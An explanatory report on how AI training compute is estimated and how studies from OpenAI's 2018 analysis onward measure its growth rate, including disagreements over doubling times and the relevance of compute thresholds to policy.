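# Measuring the growth of AI training compute, and its use as a basis for policy

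## What is training compute, and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers estimate it for systems from the perceptron of the 1950s to the language models of the 2020s, so that they can compare models and measure how fast the largest training runs grow. *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gives the usual reason for this interest. AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and only compute is easy to quantify. Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, while later datasets put the doubling time nearer six months. The European Union's AI Act now places stricter duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Most training compute figures are estimates, because developers often do not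 publish the actual number.

### What a training run computes

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use multiplication and addition to combine an input with a large set of numbers, called parameters, and produce an output. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, such as images or tokens (short pieces of text). For each example, it makes a forward pass, which calculates the network's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error in that output. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Going through the whole dataset once is called an epoch.

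Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, and the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices depends on their size, not their values. A network of fixed design therefore needs the same number of operations for every image of a given size. Anyone who knows the design and the number of examples can calculate the total years later without access to the machines.

In this literature, "training compute" normally means the compute used in a model's final training run. Developers usually train a model several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but their papers seldom report these trial runs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore records only the final run for each of the 123 models in its dataset.

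### Units

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s and so can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

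A model's training compute does not depend on the speed of the chip or cluster that trains it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This would take a single H100 ten years at its full rated speed, and ten thousand of them about nine hours. Amodei and Hernandez tracked compute per model, rather than chip speed or data centre capacity, because they thought it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

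OpenAI's unit was the petaflop/s-day (pfs-day), the amount of computation done in one day at 10^15 operations per second. It measures a total, as a kilowatt-hour does for energy. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one pfs-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20.

Estimates of training compute depend on two counting conventions. Matrix multiplication consists mostly of multiply-adds, and most researchers count each as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds. Some software counts a multiply-add as one, and a reader who misses this will be off by a factor of two. OpenAI also counted every addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision, although chips perform low-precision arithmetic much faster. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of the research institute that keeps the largest dataset of this kind, follows the same rule.

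### Counting the operations in the model

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the network's design:

C = operations per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass calculates two gradients for each layer, one for its weights and one for its inputs, and that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. This two-to-one ratio is a rule of thumb. It falls to one to one for a network's first layer, and it can rise to three to one when the computer updates the weights after small batches of examples.

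AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, shows the method at work. One forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, the training set held 1.2 million images, and training ran for 90 epochs:

1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0056 pfs-days. OpenAI's appendix prints 0.0054 for the same factors, a small slip that makes no difference at this level of precision.

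For a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the count collapses into a much shorter formula. A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs has about N × M weights, and for each token the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass therefore costs two FLOP per parameter per token, and the factor of 3 turns this into six:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

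*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sets out this calculation in an appendix. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 1.746 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per pfs-day gives 3,640 pfs-days, the figure people usually cite.

The formula ignores attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. Brown and colleagues justify this by noting that attention typically takes less than 10% of the compute in the models they examined. The formula also ignores differences in software, which change the true count somewhat. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies the formula to every run so that comparisons between runs do not depend on how engineers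 implemented them.

More serious mistakes come from counting parameters that a token doesn't use. In Google's T5, half of the network processes the input and the other half generates the output. Each token passes through only half of the parameters, so Brown and colleagues multiply by 3 instead of the usual 6. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a small part of a large network. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. Training on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters are counted. Counting all of them would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

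Word embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, also add parameters without adding operations, which matters for small models with large vocabularies. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer calculation estimates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer at 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18 when applied to all 210 million parameters, and 6.7 × 10^18 when the 62 million in the embedding tables are left out.

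### Multiplying chips by time

When a paper describes the hardware better than the network, researchers start from the machines:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed during the run as a share of its peak speed. The AlexNet paper reports training for between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At full speed for five and a half days, the two chips would have performed 0.0174 pfs-days of work. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% utilisation and got 0.0058 pfs-days, compared with 0.0054 from counting operations.

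So close a match is partly luck. An assumed utilisation of 25% would have given 0.0043, and 50% would have given 0.0087. OpenAI worked several other models both ways, and the results, in pfs-days, show a more ordinary spread:

| Model | Counting operations | Chips and time | Utilisation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 33% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 33% |
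| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 | 33% |

These are the figures as OpenAI printed them, and some of the arithmetic is off. The factors in the Seq2Seq count multiply to about 0.13, not 0.085, and those in the VGG time estimate multiply to about 0.10, not 0.12. Even so, the two methods stay well within the factor of 2 to 3 that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. In most cases they also checked the result with the model's developers. They warned that the hardware method alone can easily be off by a factor of 2.

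Most of the risk of error lies in the utilisation guess, because the estimate is directly proportional to it. Chips run below their peak speed because memory often supplies numbers more slowly than a processor can multiply them, and because the network between chips adds delays when many share a job. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks where nothing better is known. The measurements it collects vary widely, with 30% to 75% in its own tests on single chips, 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's language model LaMDA. Engineers usually measure utilisation with a profiler, a program that counts a network's operations. Epoch AI found that profilers can overcount or undercount badly, and these errors carry over into the measured utilisation rate.

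The assumed utilisation can change the estimate substantially. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) apply the hardware method in the EU's guidelines to estimate the compute that Thomson Reuters used to train an existing open-weight model further. They based the utilisation for each stage on measurements from a smaller model. It was 85% in a first stage on long sequences and 35% in an early stage of reinforcement learning, where the model trains on scores for its answers. The total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% throughout. The 35% has an uncertainty of 16.5 percentage points, so this estimate is uncertain too, though that stage accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

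A chip's peak speed depends on the numerical format, which developers do not always report. OpenAI reported that training Image GPT, a 2020 model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, but did not name the format. Epoch AI assumes the 16-bit format, because a large company in 2020 would probably have used it, and estimates 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP with 30% utilisation. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers also did not report the format, the assumed format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

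For these reasons Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. It also grades each entry by its 90% confidence interval, which is within a factor of 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. GPT-4 is in the last group because OpenAI did not disclose the details, so the estimate depends on second-hand reports.

### From estimates to a growth rate

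To get a trend, researchers plot each model's training compute against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years and b is the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so b alone determines the growth rate. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 / b months. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

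| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | about 5× | about 3,000× |
| 5.7 months | about 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| 24 months | about 1.4× | about 6× |

The top row is OpenAI's 2018 rate and the bottom row is Moore's law, in its popular form of a doubling every two years. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.2 months. After five years, doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months lead to totals that differ by a factor of about 140.

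Errors in individual estimates can have little effect on the slope. If every estimate is half the true value, the line moves down but its slope stays the same. Random errors mostly widen the uncertainty. To allow for them, Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap, refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. Each time, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, a range based on the differences they had seen between the two methods. For 98 models from 2010 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2.

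An error that changes over time would bias the estimated growth rate. If utilisation had doubled over six years while researchers kept assuming 33%, hardware-based estimates would understate growth by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, which is small compared with the measured rate of about 0.6. Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation has risen, but left the increase out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the effect minor.

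The choice of models and years can change the slope much more than that. Sevilla and colleagues included models that met criteria such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or a significant advance on the state of the art; for models from 2020 onward, they relied on their own judgement. This kind of sample tracks well-known research in general. To study the frontier, Epoch AI excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base model and keeps only those that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. A dataset of record-setting models is narrower still, and Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting lines to it because a few very expensive projects can dominate the result.

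The estimated doubling time depends just as much on the years covered. In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, it is 3.7 months for models from AlexNet in September 2012 to the end of 2017, and 5.7 months when models up to February 2022 are included. The change is greater for the largest models alone, from 3.0 months for seven models from late 2015 to the end of 2017 to 10.7 months for nineteen models up to 2022.

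Researchers must also decide how to treat outliers. Sevilla and colleagues removed five models, often from unusual fields such as poker, whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of other models from about the same time. They kept the models with exceptionally high compute but treated them as a separate group, and they acknowledge that they picked these by eye and then chose a cutoff to match. Loosening the cutoff expanded this group from 20 models to 32 and lengthened the doubling time of its compute from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

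Growth estimates are steadier when they use longer series with more models. Epoch AI repeated its analysis of frontier models using the top 5, 10 and 15 models at each date and starting years from 2017 to 2019, and the growth rate stayed about the same. In 2024 it also fitted separate trends to notable models, frontier models, top language models and the leading companies' best models. All four showed recent growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

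## What did OpenAI's 2018 analysis find, and what did it claim?

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from *AI and compute*, a blog post OpenAI published on 16 May 2018. Amodei and Hernandez built the post around a chart that plots the training compute of 15 AI systems against time, with a line fitted through the points. They also argued that the growth might well continue for some years and that people should start work on AI safety at once. The chart alone is not enough to support these arguments, which drew most of the early criticism.

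### Fifteen systems and one line

The chart starts with AlexNet in 2012 and ends in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves. It also includes image classifiers, translation and speech systems, an automated search for network designs, and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

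Amodei and Hernandez reported that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 330,000 times AlexNet's 0.0056. Growth of 300,000-fold takes 18.2 doublings, or 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, 61 months after AlexNet, so the total growth matches the trend line's doubling time. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown about sixfold in that time, though Amodei and Hernandez give sevenfold.

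The post first appeared with slightly different numbers. A day later, the forecasting research group AI Impacts quoted them in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) as a doubling time of 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law, which would have yielded 12-fold growth. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman repeated these figures to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives the next month, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018). OpenAI later changed them to 3.4 months, two years and sevenfold. The fitted line probably did not change, because the original caption, which AI Impacts also copied, gave a doubling time of 3.43 months. Articles that cite 3.5 months are citing the same study.

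The sample has only fifteen points, and a few of them have a lot of influence. The trend doesn't depend only on the two board-game programs at the top of the chart, though. Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 pfs-days, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which also works out at a doubling every 3.5 months. The 79 is a rough estimate. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version with a known training time, but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez used the geometric mean of that range, about 32. Using 10 or 100 instead would give doubling times of about 4.0 or 3.1 months.

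The lowest point on the chart is DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It used 0.000027 pfs-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total, which was not a lot of compute for its time. DQN's point is far below the trend line and near its start, which makes the slope steeper.

The selection criteria also limit what the trend line describes. In an appendix, Amodei and Hernandez list important results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which used 0.089 pfs-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much four months later. On a line from AlexNet to the transformer, compute would double roughly every 14 months. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes projects that used a lot of compute, and the compute used in influential AI research in general may have grown much more slowly.

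### Why the largest runs grew

Amodei and Hernandez divide the history into four periods by what limited the size of a training run. In this table, GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks.

| Period | Typical hardware for a large run | Compute in pfs-days | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Few researchers used GPUs | none given | Hardware too slow for the results on the chart |
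| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 | Few labs had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1–10 | Diminishing returns from splitting the data among chips |
| 2016–2017 | Many GPUs or TPUs with faster connections | none given; 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero | New methods raised the limit, at least for some applications |

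The limit in the third period comes from how engineers usually divide training among chips. Each chip processes a different part of a batch of examples, and the computer averages the results before adjusting the parameters. Past a certain size, a bigger batch improves each adjustment very little, so extra chips are mostly wasted. Around 2016 researchers found ways to make very large batches work, as well as tasks that are easier to divide. The network-design search on the chart trained 12,800 separate small networks, which could be divided among hundreds of chips. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games can also run in parallel.

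Faster chips therefore explain only part of the growth. Amodei and Hernandez say the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Their worked examples support this. AlexNet trained on 2 chips for five and a half days, and Xception, an image network from 2016, trained on 60 chips for 30 days. Xception used about 870 times as much compute, with 30 times as many chips, each 5.4 times as fast, running 5.5 times as long. The network-design search used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet, and each was less than three times as fast. For Xception, longer runs contributed about as much as faster chips, though Amodei and Hernandez don't mention them in their explanation.

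In an interview published as *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez later credited the change to AlexNet, which beat older image-recognition systems by a wide margin and made the commercial uses obvious. He said companies and researchers could respond quickly because a great many chips were already in use for other work, such as running video games, whereas training more researchers takes years.

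### The trend before 2012

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the chart backwards in an addendum, *Compute used in older headline results*. They added about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959. Training compute in these systems doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The 3.4-month doubling trend began around then.

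The two-year doubling time is fairly reliable even though the older data are poor. Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude on the older points, compared with a factor of 2 to 3 for the newer ones. But doubling every two years for 53 years multiplies compute by about 100 million, so even if that total were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the doubling time would still be between about 1.8 and 2.3 years.

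In the addendum, Sastry and colleagues also claimed that the booms and "winters" in AI funding had little effect on the compute that researchers used for training. A footnote narrows this claim considerably. The data cover only systems that learn, and leave out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which attracted much of the investment in that era. Sastry and colleagues thought the break in 2012 probably reflected both limits on available compute and people's willingness to pay for larger experiments, but added that the data alone could not support a strong conclusion.

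### What OpenAI inferred from the trend

The chart is good evidence that compute is "unusually quantifiable", as Amodei and Hernandez put it. They also wrote that in many domains more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, though sometimes massive compute only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. The chart can't be used to test this link because it has no measure of performance, and it is hard to think of one that would cover both a Go program and a translation system.

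OpenAI's 2018 analysis measured compute per model rather than total capacity. Training can only be split across so many chips, so a company with an enormous data centre may be unable to use all of it on one model. That is a sound reason to ignore total capacity, but it doesn't show that compute per model tracks how powerful the best models are, which was still an assumption in 2018. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the study had not established whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms, only that it was measurable and worth attention.

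Amodei and Hernandez worded their forecast cautiously, writing that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine several of the new methods of parallel training. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Most neural-network computing still went into running finished models, so companies could buy large fleets of chips for that and use them for training too. The world's hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year, they wrote, so absolute limits remained far away.

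That last point is weaker than it sounds. A trillion dollars is 200,000 times five million, and compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows that much in five years. Cheaper chips would add some time, but probably not much.

Brockman was bolder in Congress, saying that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that current methods allowed substantial increases every year for at least five more years. He put the figures in a section of his testimony on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might arrive sooner than people commonly expect. He did not claim that compute would be enough to produce AGI, and said it would be unwise to be too confident either way.

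The call for safety work depends less on the forecast. Amodei and Hernandez argued that even a reasonable potential for rapid increases in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use immediately. Someone could accept this argument and still think the trend would probably stop. But the argument requires that more compute brings more capability, which Amodei and Hernandez assumed.

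Sastry and colleagues concluded more concretely in the addendum that policymakers should consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive. The data support this fairly directly, since a university on a steady budget soon can't reproduce headline results if they need ten times as much compute every year. Hernandez made the same case to Koehler and colleagues with a comparison from physics, saying he did not want all the particle accelerators to be in private hands. The study did not measure how much compute academics had, though, so it could not show how large the gap was.

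### The first replies

In July 2018 Carey asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise almost as fast as its compute. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak.

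Carey's calculation has a small slip. He worked out that a tenfold increase takes 0.97 years and then used this number as if it were the growth per year, which should be 1.03 factors of ten. Correcting it brings the limits slightly closer:

| Who pays | Ceiling for one experiment | Years left, as Carey printed them | Years left, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
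| US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |

If specialised chips made compute 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual fall in price, the growth in training compute could continue for another three or four years. It could therefore last about ten years at most, unless the economy itself began to grow tenfold a year. It could end sooner if AI research paid off less than investors hoped. Carey thought Brockman's figure of five years was bold, because on these estimates private companies would have dropped out by then.

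The same essay gives a reason to take the trend seriously even if it didn't last long. Carey compared it with the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, a rough proxy for what a machine might need to learn as much as an adult knows if its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person does. The median estimate was 7 million pfs-days, which the trend would pass within three and a half years. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 pfs-days, and AlphaGo Zero's training had already used more than the lowest estimate to learn a single game. Because the range is so wide, the comparison is little help in predicting when to expect human-level AI.

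Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought that the trend could just as easily be a reason to expect less progress. People already knew roughly how far AI had come since 2012, and anyone who assumed that compute was growing at the pace of Moore's law would have credited that progress to two or three doublings. There had actually been 18, so each doubling contributed about a seventh as much as they had thought. And if compute drove the progress and its growth can't last, progress should slow when the money runs out. Garfinkel regarded this as the default reading, because in other fields, such as drug development, people usually see rising spending for steady results as a bad sign.

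Garfinkel allowed for one exception. If AI systems become far more capable at some threshold of compute, perhaps near that of the human brain, faster growth would reach that threshold sooner, provided the money didn't run out first. He doubted that anyone could make each step of this argument convincing. He also pointed out that the data cover only the best-funded projects, so they imply little about future progress if the compute available to a typical talented researcher matters more.

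Garfinkel's argument depends on how well people could judge AI's progress. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is much larger than people thought, then either the algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than they seemed. Garfinkel's argument requires the first. The post treats him as probably right by default, but leaves some room for the second because impressions of capability were vague. In reply to a commenter, the author conceded that Garfinkel would be right if there were an agreed measure of the distance to human-level AI and researchers had known roughly where AI stood on it before OpenAI published its chart.

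When Koehler and colleagues interviewed Hernandez in 2020, he took a position between the two. He agreed that progress would slow if the trend had been driving it and then ended. Still, the finding had moved him modestly towards expecting more progress, for a reason close to the threshold argument. The main techniques behind AlexNet had existed for a decade or two before there was enough compute to make them work well, and he thought another tenfold increase could unlock something else in the same way. Nobody knew at what level of compute that would happen, and he did not think the data settled the question.

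## Did the 2018 trend continue, and why do studies disagree on the rate?

The compute behind the largest training runs kept growing after 2018, but more slowly than OpenAI's trend line. Later studies report doubling times from under four months to more than two years. Most of that spread comes from which models and years each study includes. Two Go programs that DeepMind trained in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, also have a large effect on the estimates because they used far more compute than other developers' models of the time. The best-supported estimate for the years since 2018 is growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, compared with 11.5 at OpenAI's rate.

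### Did growth stall before GPT-3?

In April 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. By OpenAI's own figures, 3,640 and 1,860 pfs-days, the ratio was nearer two. Either way, the record doubled at most once in the 31 months between them. At OpenAI's rate it would have doubled about nine times, reaching about 550 times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

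Lyzhov's comparison covers only records, so it depends almost entirely on two models. Later that year, in *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim (2021) fitted a trend to a wider sample of 57 models from 1957 to 2021. He included models that were important publications, had many citations or held a record on a common benchmark. In this sample, compute doubled every 18 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. For the years OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, Heim got 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. So the slower overall rate comes from the 28 newer models in his sample, not from a different way of estimating compute.

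Heim's data also support Lyzhov's point about the top of the range. Only GPT-3, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and Google's chatbot Meena had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. The compute used by a typical well-known model could therefore grow several-fold each year even while the record barely rose.

Heim, posting as lennart, told a reader that the 6.2-month figure leaves out outliers and that the doubling time for all his models was about seven months. That is growth of 3.3× a year instead of 3.8×, a difference that compounds to a factor of about two over five years.

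In January 2022, Lohn and Musser, two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, took the opposite view from Lyzhov. They wrote in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report with the same title as OpenAI's post, that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. Their own figures don't support this. They put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's, which is 19.2 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 140 million.

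The mismatch, a factor of more than 200, is easy to overlook because Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with a fitted line instead of with AlexNet. Their line reached 20,000 pfs-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3, which used about a fifth of that. This gap looks small on a chart that covers so many orders of magnitude. But the same line, extended back to September 2012, gives about 0.00014 pfs-days, a fortieth of what AlexNet used. Because AlexNet was well above the line and GPT-3 was below it, compute grew more slowly between the two models than the line implies.

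This also explains why Lyzhov saw a stall where Lohn and Musser saw a trend almost on schedule. Lohn and Musser's trend line gives about 36 pfs-days for October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times that. GPT-3 was therefore hardly an advance on AlphaGo Zero, even though it was only eight months behind the line.

### Two kinds of model

A month after the CSET report, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published an enlarged version of Heim's dataset. They found that compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 (19 models, 95% interval 17 to 29 months). From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for 72 "regular-scale" models (4.3 to 9.0). They fitted a separate line to 16 "large-scale" models that used exceptionally high compute for their time, beginning with the first AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute for these models started at least a hundred times above the regular trend and doubled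 every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1).

Sevilla and colleagues date the start of fast growth to about 2010, two years earlier than OpenAI did. They point out that researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006 and had built networks about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. They also see a change of slope at AlexNet but no jump in compute. The start date hardly affects the estimated doubling time for all models, which is 5.6 months starting from 2010 and 5.7 months starting from 2012.

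The subject of the research affects the measured growth rate more. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for 36 language models and every 6.0 months for 25 vision models. For 13 game-playing systems, the central estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, but the interval is wide enough to include shrinking compute, so Sevilla and colleagues concluded that games have no consistent trend. The lowest and highest points on OpenAI's chart, DQN and AlphaGo Zero, were both game-playing systems.

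The rate for large-scale models is much less certain than the rate for regular ones. Depending on exactly which models count, the same paper gives 9.9, 10.3 or 10.7 months, and Sevilla and colleagues say the apparent slowdown could be noise. They also suggest several real causes:

- a global chip shortage from 2020, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price
- the difficulty of building and running very large clusters
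- limits on budgets
- large models that companies never disclosed.

Rough cost estimates in the same paper suggest that the record moved so little because DeepMind had paid an unusual amount for AlphaGo Zero and nobody spent as much again for some years. Outside analysts put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar in 2019 at $12 million and GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million. If these figures are roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute for about an eighth of the money. The estimates vary a lot, though. Carey had put AlphaGo Zero's cost at only $10 million.

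### Why the 2018 rate was so high

Sevilla and colleagues had 31 models from the same years, twice as many as OpenAI, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample is not the main reason for its fast rate. They then split the data at AlphaZero, the last model on OpenAI's chart. The table shows the doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets. The large-scale series begins in late 2015.

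| Models | AlexNet to AlphaZero, 2012–2017 | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (62) | 5.7 (93) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (24) | 4.2 (47) | 5.7 (72) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (7) | 8.7 (15) | 10.7 (19) |

The seven large-scale models did the most to raise OpenAI's rate. Their training compute doubled every 3.0 months in the last two years of the period, and without them the doubling time for the whole window is 4.5 months. But the 3.7-month estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months includes the 5.7 months for the whole decade, so data ending in 2017 are consistent with compute doubling about every six months all along.

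In the top row of the table, compute doubled every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, yet growth over the whole period is slower than in either part. This is because the earlier fitted line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one begins at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower, so a single line through all the points is flatter than both.

The Go programs explain part of that drop because they raise the end of the earlier trend line. They can't explain all of it, since the regular-scale models also show a fivefold drop. The sample probably changed too. It includes twice as many models from the four years after AlphaZero as from the five years before it, and larger samples tend to include more projects with modest budgets.

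Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differs from OpenAI's. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a group of large-scale models may have split off from the rest in late 2015, in which case OpenAI combined two groups with different trends. They prefer the second explanation because training compute for regular models grew at about the same rate before and after 2017, and because a sudden rise in funding could account for the large-scale models. The evidence for a split is fairly weak, since they chose the large-scale models partly by eye and write in their conclusion that they are "not confident" in the distinction. On either explanation, OpenAI's data ended just after the most expensive models had quickly pushed up the top of the range.

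AlphaGo Zero used more compute than the longer-term trend would predict for its date, so growth looks too fast when measured up to it and too slow when measured from it. Compute doubled every 3.3 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but took about 32 months to double from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that compute doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Measured directly from AlexNet to GPT-4, the doubling time is 5.0 months.

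Sevilla and colleagues tested this on models that set a new record for compute between 2016 and 2022. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, there are seven such models, and their compute doubled every 8.5 months according to the paper's results table, though its text says one year. Without the two Go programs there are nine, because some later models that used less compute than those programs now count as records. The doubling time falls to 7.5 months, and the fitted trend line explains 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

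### Testing for a slowdown

If compute growth among the largest models slowed, a line with one bend should fit the data better than a straight line. Lohn (2023) tested this in *Scaling AI*, a second CSET report, using Sevilla and colleagues' dataset. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. The bent line fit far better, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters, and he put the chance that the straight line was the better model at one in fifty million.

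Lohn's test shows that growth at the top slowed, but he did not report how fast it was afterwards. His other evidence is weaker. He noted that OpenAI took about 250 days to get from the first GPT to the second, 500 days to the third and 1,000 to the fourth. Longer gaps don't necessarily mean slower growth, because each step can be bigger. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute grew about 4.4× a year over that gap of almost three years. He also found that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, mostly download small ones. The site doesn't offer the most capable commercial models, so its downloads are weak evidence of how large a model companies would train.

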